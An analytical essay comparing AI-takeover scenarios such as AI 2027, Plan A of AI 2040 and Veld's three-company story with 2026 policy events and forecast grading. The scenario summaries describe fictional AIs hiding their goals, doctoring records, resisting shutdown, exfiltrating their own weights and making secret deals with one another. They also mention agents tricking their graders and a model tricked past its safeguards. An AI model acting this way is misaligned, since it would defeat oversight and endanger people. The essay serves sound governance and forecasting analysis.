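Aschenbrenner wants checks on the Project. He would involve Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm the Project's leaders, noting that even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. But he admits that hardly anyone has worked out what those checks would be. Until somebody does, government control mostly moves the danger from a CEO to a president. It would reduce the danger only if the AIs refused unlawful orders and people outside the executive could inspect them.

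### Plan A: acting before the explosion

*AI 2040* has governments act before a runaway intelligence explosion starts, so that no president or CEO has an overwhelming lead to fight over. It proposes some rules as early as 2027. Companies would publish their Specs and give government auditors more detail, so that officials could check for hidden agendas. The paper also proposes protecting whistleblowers, tracking AI chips and bringing more AI experts into government.

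Their most ambitious early proposal is a cap on research. A company might have to use 80% of its computing power to serve customers, leaving only 20% for research and development. OpenBrain, by contrast, uses only 13% of its chips to serve customers at the end of 2027. A cap would slow the research loop and leave the company with more capacity to sell AI than to use it internally. That should keep the gap between internal and public models small, although a company could still keep its best model in-house and serve customers with an older one.

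The main deal comes in 2029, when the US and China stop new development for about six months while they set up inspections. After that, a rule called total research transparency requires frontier companies to publish what happens in their research data centres, including their models' designs and training methods. Customers' conversations stay private, and so do the model weights, because terrorists who had the weights could strip out the safeguards. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic post on the EA Forum, calls this rule the plan's "beating heart". A company that has to publish its methods can't keep a large lead for long, and it would struggle to hide a secret loyalty in its models.

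The plan lets America and China cooperate without trusting each other. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can control the supply. They then trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimates that this would account for about 98.5% of all chips. If either country hid some of the remaining 1.5%, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them. This is one reason the plan aims for superintelligence in about 2040 instead of pausing indefinitely. Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars.

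The deal between America and China could collapse, and by then both countries would have far more chips and could race much faster than before. So each side builds its new data centres where its rival could destroy them without starting a world war, America in Mongolia and China in Canada. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

America makes a concession by letting China see its methods, although Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese spies are getting them anyway. America also secures some of its advantage in computing power. Each country regulates its own companies, and officials from both stay in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staff did in the Second World War while their governments spied on each other. Other countries join later, in a group called the Consortium.

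Frightened governments tend to act late. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them the US and China agree to unplug their data centres. By then it is usually too late, because a superintelligent AI has already gone rogue or done something equally drastic.

### Would anyone sign it?

Plan A's critics mostly doubt that it is politically feasible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years. Kokotajlo gives a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

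A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement thought the plan left out the most obvious political move, a government takeover of the AI companies. The Defense Production Act gives the government the legal authority, and many voters dislike the companies, so a candidate who promised a takeover could attract more voters than one who promised inspections. The reader also doubted that politicians would connect AI with China, given how little China seems to shape their foreign policy now. But Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a site on law and national security, that AI becomes so important in *AI 2027* that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI". Politicians would then have to connect AI with China, though a plan for 2027 needs some of them to do so sooner.

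*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the most detailed case against the treaty, arguing that it has careful rules for monitoring and destroying chips but almost none for settling disputes. If China thinks an American training method is unsafe, the two countries' leaders argue and threaten each other, and the outcome depends on bargaining power. Treaties normally exist partly to avoid this. The critic suggests that the plan could lead to repeated confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

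Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because radar can detect missiles, whereas experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country might also attack a rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to that danger, for example because its own economy depended less on AI.

China may not want a deal. The critic puts America's lead in AI models at about eight months and lists things China makes more of, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and humanoid robots. A confident country in that position might not accept such intrusive inspections. Kokotajlo accepted that if China caught up it would have less reason to sign, but thought America would have more.

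The critic's last objection is that inspectors could read almost everything people ask an AI. The plan would reserve some computing power for services that keep no record of customers' questions. The strictest guarantee covers the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, or one for every million without it. The plan would also ban new advanced models with open weights, which people can run on their own machines. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most other plans, because fewer companies and countries would have strong AI. He said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private computing.

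He said of the missing rules that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. That is reasonable for a first draft, but a government would need those rules before it put its data centres within a rival's reach. Another commenter doubted that any plan short of a lasting halt could avoid concentrating power, because the governments running the plan could always agree to drop its protections for everyone else. Kokotajlo thought a consortium that included several democracies would still be much better than a single dictator.

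### Washington and Anthropic in 2026

The government stepped in in 2026, and the first big clash looked little like the one in *AI 2027*. In February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from defense work, and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon went ahead with the label. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

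In *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give the leading company its rivals' chips. In the real dispute, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, a leading company that had put limits on what the government could do. Aschenbrenner's argument does not cover a company trying to check the state. Anthropic went to court, whereas the rival executives in *AI 2027* agree not to, so the scenario may make soft nationalisation look easier than it would be.

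Real officials also knew less than the officials in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government within weeks. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it.

In 2026 Trump signed an executive order with a new 30-day review period. Kasten called the period a "reasonable compromise", but thought the bigger question was what the government could learn about internal use. According to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities and seeks "trusted partners" who get early access to new models. FAS notes that the order continues earlier voluntary approaches and that the agencies run both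 processes internally. Outsiders therefore can't easily check either process, whereas Plan A would publish the research itself.

State laws are more open but require less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts are converging on published safety frameworks, and that their core elements are inspiring a possible federal bill. These frameworks describe how a company intends to manage risk, whereas Plan A would require companies to show what they were doing in their data centres. Hashim expects Washington's dysfunction to stop even the federal bill he writes about, known as GAAIA.

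The Trump administration moved much faster on Claude itself. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July that it had gone from opposing all AI regulation to ordering export controls on Claude and a stop to its deployment. Officials feared that users could trick Claude into ignoring its safeguards. Alexander, in his July post on Plan A, counts "something like the fight over Fable" among the things that *AI 2027* predicted. He cites his April 2025 summary of the scenario, where he expected AI hacking to scare people before AI bioterrorism did. He thought governments would then step in and treat the companies somewhat like uranium miners, without fully nationalising them.

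That prediction has held up well. But the dispute over Fable differs from anything that happens to OpenBrain. The president in that scenario protects OpenBrain's speed until the October leak and never stops it from selling a product. An order against deployment also does not by itself limit internal use. If a company's researchers can keep working with a model that customers have lost, the order widens the internal lead, which Plan A's rules are meant to shrink.

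Kokotajlo still found the episode encouraging because it showed that a government could change its mind quickly. But the episode would worry anyone who shares Forethought's concern about heads of state, because a president who can stop a company's product that quickly can also threaten to do so to get something else from the company.

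## Which assumptions change the ending

Four of these stories start with OpenBrain in 2027, and each leaves somebody different in control. Control goes to a hostile AI in the race ending of *AI 2027*, to a committee of executives and officials in the slowdown ending, and to the chief executive in Kastner's scenario. In the story AI Futures published in January 2026, an American-led world government shares outer space with two hostile AIs. Because the four have so much in common, it is fairly easy to find where they differ.

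### What the vote bought

The race and slowdown endings are identical until the Oversight Committee's 6–4 vote in October 2027. Both later include much the same peace treaty, with the leading American and Chinese AIs agreeing to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will hold both countries to the peace. The treaty hides a private bargain between the AIs. In the race ending, neither AI cares about people, so Consensus-1 doesn't either, and in 2030 it kills everyone.

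In the slowdown ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is loyal to its makers and reports its whole negotiation with the Chinese AI to the White House. The Chinese AI betrays China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. In 2030 it sabotages Beijing's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup and elections follow. Other countries join a world government under obvious American control.

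The vote for caution gives OpenBrain time to find out what is wrong with Agent-4. The company cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question frozen copies from different weeks, each in isolation, and the copies contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had largely worked out how AIs like itself think and had hidden this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model whose reasoning people can read. If the copies had given consistent answers, the vote for caution might have led to much the same ending as the reckless vote.

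*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". Harms expects Agent-4 to have escaped its data centre as a precaution, partly because it would have read *AI 2027* and known that a committee might vote to shut it down. Kokotajlo has since agreed, in his comments on the AI Futures story, that it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

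The short summary of AI 2027 labels the slowdown ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover", and the public does well because the committee happens to use its power decently. If someone had planted a secret loyalty in the models beforehand, and OpenBrain had not returned to readable models, the ending would be something like Kastner's scenario.

### Three companies, a month apart

Steven Veld wrote the January 2026 story during a training programme for AI safety researchers, with help from the AI Futures team. He put OpenBrain's American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, only a month behind it, made Agent-4 fight back when people try to shut it down, and made alignment slightly easier.

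After NeuroMorph's model causes the hospital deaths in the spring, the company raises the share of its computing power it spends on safety from 4% to 9% and gets better at spotting deception in a model's internal activity. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's detection method to train Elara-3, which turns out to be honest. OpenBrain spends 3% on safety, and its model, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned.

In September, Agent-4 expects its makers to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. DeepCent's AI also has hidden goals and already runs most of the company's research. The two AIs join forces, and each needs the other too much to betray it. After a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4 in October, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge, and the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Agent-4 has already doctored its records, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human scientists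 can't tell for certain which AI is lying, but officials decide that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president has it shut down. DeepCent freezes its copies too, but by then Agent-4 has sent itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

In November Agent-4 publishes its own weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, saying that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance and offering to help them catch up. Washington responds by setting aside 15% of America's AI computing power for countries that accept inspections, and by giving its closest allies limited votes on a new Oversight Committee. It also breaks up OpenBrain by giving most of the company's chips to Elaris under the Defense Production Act, the same law that rescues OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. More than a dozen countries, including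 Russia, India and Brazil, reject the American offer and start using Agent-4.

By December the two hostile AIs control weapons in many countries, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and that chance will shrink as Elara-3 improves. Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war. The two AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone, China's AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter to manage for America and its allies.

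Elara-3 takes the offer to the White House, which accepts. Other governments hear only about an arms control treaty. To enforce it, countries shut down about 90% of their AI computing power for the first few months of 2028, until new chips are ready that can run only the AIs' jointly designed successor. Decades later, America leads a world government, and humanity has lost three-quarters of the universe.

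Veld was surprised that his ending came so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He had first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many countries, but both ran into problems. Because he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, he doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. He also thought the treaty could plausibly collapse into world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. The ending is therefore weaker evidence than the events leading up to it. Kokotajlo found the plot "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he said that sudden upheavals followed by a grand treaty happen quite often in his team's war games.

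A reader of the story doubted that anyone would care about four hospital deaths, and guessed that an AI would have to accidentally kill about 10,000 people to change the politics. The challenge is fair because the deaths push NeuroMorph into its safety research, which Elaris needs to build Elara-3.

Having three leading companies also raises the chance that at least one builds an AI that does what it should, but lowers the chance that all of them do. If each has an independent 30% chance, at least one succeeds 66% of the time, and all three succeed less than 3% of the time. Under these assumptions, the most likely result is a mixture of good and bad AIs, and the ending depends on whether the good ones can hold back the others. (Real companies use similar methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.) Veld thinks an honest AI has an advantage because testers can't find contradictions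 in the truth, and it may have people on its side. A dishonest AI can break laws without asking anybody, and can attack wherever attack is easier than defence.

### Five assumptions compared

| Text | Size of the lead | Does alignment work? | Who commands the AI | What the state knows | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's Omega Team | Enormous within a day | Only while the team keeps the AI locked up | The team | Nothing | None |
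| Aschenbrenner | Depends on stopping leaks to China | Solvable, in his view, but unsolved | The US government | Nearly everything, once it runs the project | China, if it steals the secrets |
| *AI 2027*, race | Years of normal progress | No | The committee on paper, the AI in practice | What the AI can do, but not what it wants | China, two to three months behind |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Lost, then rebuilt by merger | Yes, after a return to readable models | The Oversight Committee | As much as the company's leaders | China, level for a while |
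| CEO scenario | Three to six months in early 2028 | Yes | The CEO, in secret | Not whom the AI obeys | Other US companies, until the merger |
| Three-company race | One month, then none | At Elaris, but not at OpenBrain or DeepCent | A committee commands Elara-3, nobody commands Agent-4 | It tests the models but misses the theft | One month behind, then China pulls ahead |
| Forethought | Big enough that nobody else can check the AI | Mostly | A few leaders | Too little, unless the plotter is head of state | Too far behind to help |
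| *AI 2040* | Small, by treaty | Probably, with a decade more to work on it | Many companies, under inspection | Nearly all frontier research | Level |

Alignment changes the ending most. It determines whether otherwise similar events lead to the race ending or the slowdown ending, and so whether AIs or people finish in charge. Which people hold power depends on who commands the AI, and an AI that obeys perfectly makes a coup easier.

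Close rivals can also change the ending, because they can check the leader's AI and compete with it for influence. In Kastner's story, the rivals restrain the CEO until the government merges them into his company. In Veld's story, they supply the only trustworthy AI. But Veld changed several assumptions together, so it is impossible to tell from his story how much of the better outcome comes from the rivals and how much from his assumption that alignment is easier.

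What the government knows affects the ending less than one might expect. Officials sit on the committee in both endings of *AI 2027* and have the same evidence in each. They also sit on it in Kastner's version, where they achieve nothing. They would need to know the AI's goals, which requires someone who can read its thoughts or test it with an equally capable AI.

In AI 2027, the committee's main reason for carrying on in October 2027 is that China is two months behind, so a one-year lead would make it easier to stop and fix Agent-4. It would also give a CEO far longer to use an AI that nobody else could check. A large lead is therefore more dangerous if alignment is easy than if it is hard, because less of the extra time is needed for safety.

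Veld expects the year of the takeoff, the climb from automated research to superintelligence, to matter less than its speed. He kept 2027 to avoid altering too much at once, and thinks events would run in much the same way in 2030 or 2035. The *AI 2027* team thinks the climb, which fills 2027 in their story, could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, it would take five years. Several rounds of public releases and at least one presidential election would happen in that time, and a company would find it much harder to stay ahead or keep quiet for that long.

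### Speed and concentration, varied on purpose

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, separates two of these assumptions: whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and whether one actor or several control the best systems. Its five scenarios range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, and each has two endings.

In the scenario called Plateau, companies run out of good training data and AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and cheap models that run on phones become widespread. In the other the run works, but FrontierAI gains little power from it because rivals hire away its researchers and learn how they did it. Four months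 later a competitor has a similar model and lets anyone download it. By December a group of researchers has removed the model's safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking.

In another scenario, Big AI, agents are capable but still need human supervision. After a series of deepfake crises, the United States moves to restrict models that anyone can download, and a handful of companies come to control the AI that everybody uses. In one ending, "Silicon blackmail", even governments can't challenge them. Customers' dependence is enough to give the companies this power, without a superintelligence or a robot army. The two scenarios suggest that whether a lead lasts matters at least as much as how quickly it grows. The think tank chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought and to help officials test policies, so they aren't a sample of likely outcomes.

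### War games as evidence

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, without planning the ending. When they reached an ending, they scrapped everything and did it again. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was "our best guess at each moment" of the most likely continuation. This process produced the race ending. The team wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because it wanted a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs, and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts. Kokotajlo also had some record as a forecaster. His 2021 scenario got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT it predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs.

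Exercises like these are good for finding moves that a lone writer would miss, but they can't reliably show how likely an ending is, because the players aren't real presidents and the organisers choose the starting position. Harms urged Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how his games end, but so far Kokotajlo has mostly offered impressions.

The most useful published account comes from a different game, Intelligence Rising, in which players run countries and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators learned from 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the game. Government policy was usually slow and reactive. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. These findings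 all fit *AI 2027* quite well.

The game's endings fit less well. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so there were several winners. Companies lined up behind their own governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winners from deploying what they had built. This resembles Veld's story, with its drone strike and nuclear threats, more than one in which a single company quietly wins. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from the memories of three facilitators and the game assumes a race from the start.

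Games with government officials are also becoming more common. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. The exercises simulated a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, so they test how a government handles an emergency and show little about a company with a secret lead.

### The cost of detail

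A detailed story feels more believable than a vague one, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true. Kastner's ending could be split into five steps: one company gets far ahead, its AI does what the developers intend, the CEO gives it a secret loyalty, nobody finds out, and the government merges his rivals into his company. If each step had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, each would be more likely than not, but the chance of all five would be about 8% (0.6⁵). With ten such steps, it would be 0.6%.

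A story that always takes the most likely next step also moves too fast. Harms compares this to the planning fallacy, the habit of scheduling a project as if nothing will go wrong. If each of ten steps takes one month with 70% probability and four months otherwise, the most likely length of every step is one month, so the story takes ten months. The average is 19 months, and the chance of finishing in ten is under 3%. A writer can't fix this by adding a war or a scandal, because any particular war or scandal is also unlikely. Harms predicted in April 2025 that some improbable event would make *AI 2027* look too fast in hindsight.

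A CEO might still take power if only part of the story comes true. If the government never merges the companies, the CEO could succeed through a political ally, a hacked army or a monopoly on robots. If each of Kastner's first two steps has a 60% chance of happening, both happen 36% of the time. If four independent routes to power then remain, each with a 25% chance of working, at least one works 68% of the time. The total chance is then about 25%, three times the original figure. The AI Futures team's guess of 2% to 20% for a CEO dictatorship already includes all such routes.

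The reply has a limit, because extra routes raise the total probability only through the steps that differ between them. All four routes in this example need a company far ahead with an obedient AI, so the total cannot exceed 36%, however many such routes there are. If several companies stay level, most of the routes fail together. The assumptions that the stories share therefore matter most in judging how worried to be.

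### Marking the predictions

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the forecast was a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The median of the 15 individual predictions was 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the team considered less informative than the rest, so it averaged by category. The team had also cut its estimate of how much AI helped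 researchers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project (2026) comments that this arguably makes the grade on that measure too harsh, because AI did become more helpful during the year, from a lower starting point.

If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 events would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. On that schedule, the American presidency would change hands during the takeoff, and the new president might inherit an Oversight Committee that someone else had picked.

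The grading's estimate of the gap between companies matters more for the ending. *AI 2027* had the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but the AI Futures Project now put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader replied that it no longer made sense to name a leader, since different companies were ahead at different things. That is much closer to Veld's starting point than to *AI 2027*'s. The Claude Mythos episode, which began twelve days after the grading, also fits Veld's starting point, since a competitor caught up at hacking before Anthropic put a comparable model on general sale.

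Forecasts from outside the team have fared similarly. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post, grades eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions. It rates three as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge. The one clear miss is his expectation that openly available models would fade. A lead is worth less when outsiders can download something nearly as good, just as it is when the gaps between companies are short.

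None of these grades covers the part of the story where somebody takes power. They measure whether AI is improving and selling roughly as the writers expected. The first year of *AI 2027* was the easiest to predict because it mostly continued existing trends. The later predictions will be harder to grade, since some of the people they describe have read them. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. If officials step in earlier than they do in the story, partly because they took the forecast seriously, the forecast will look wrong.
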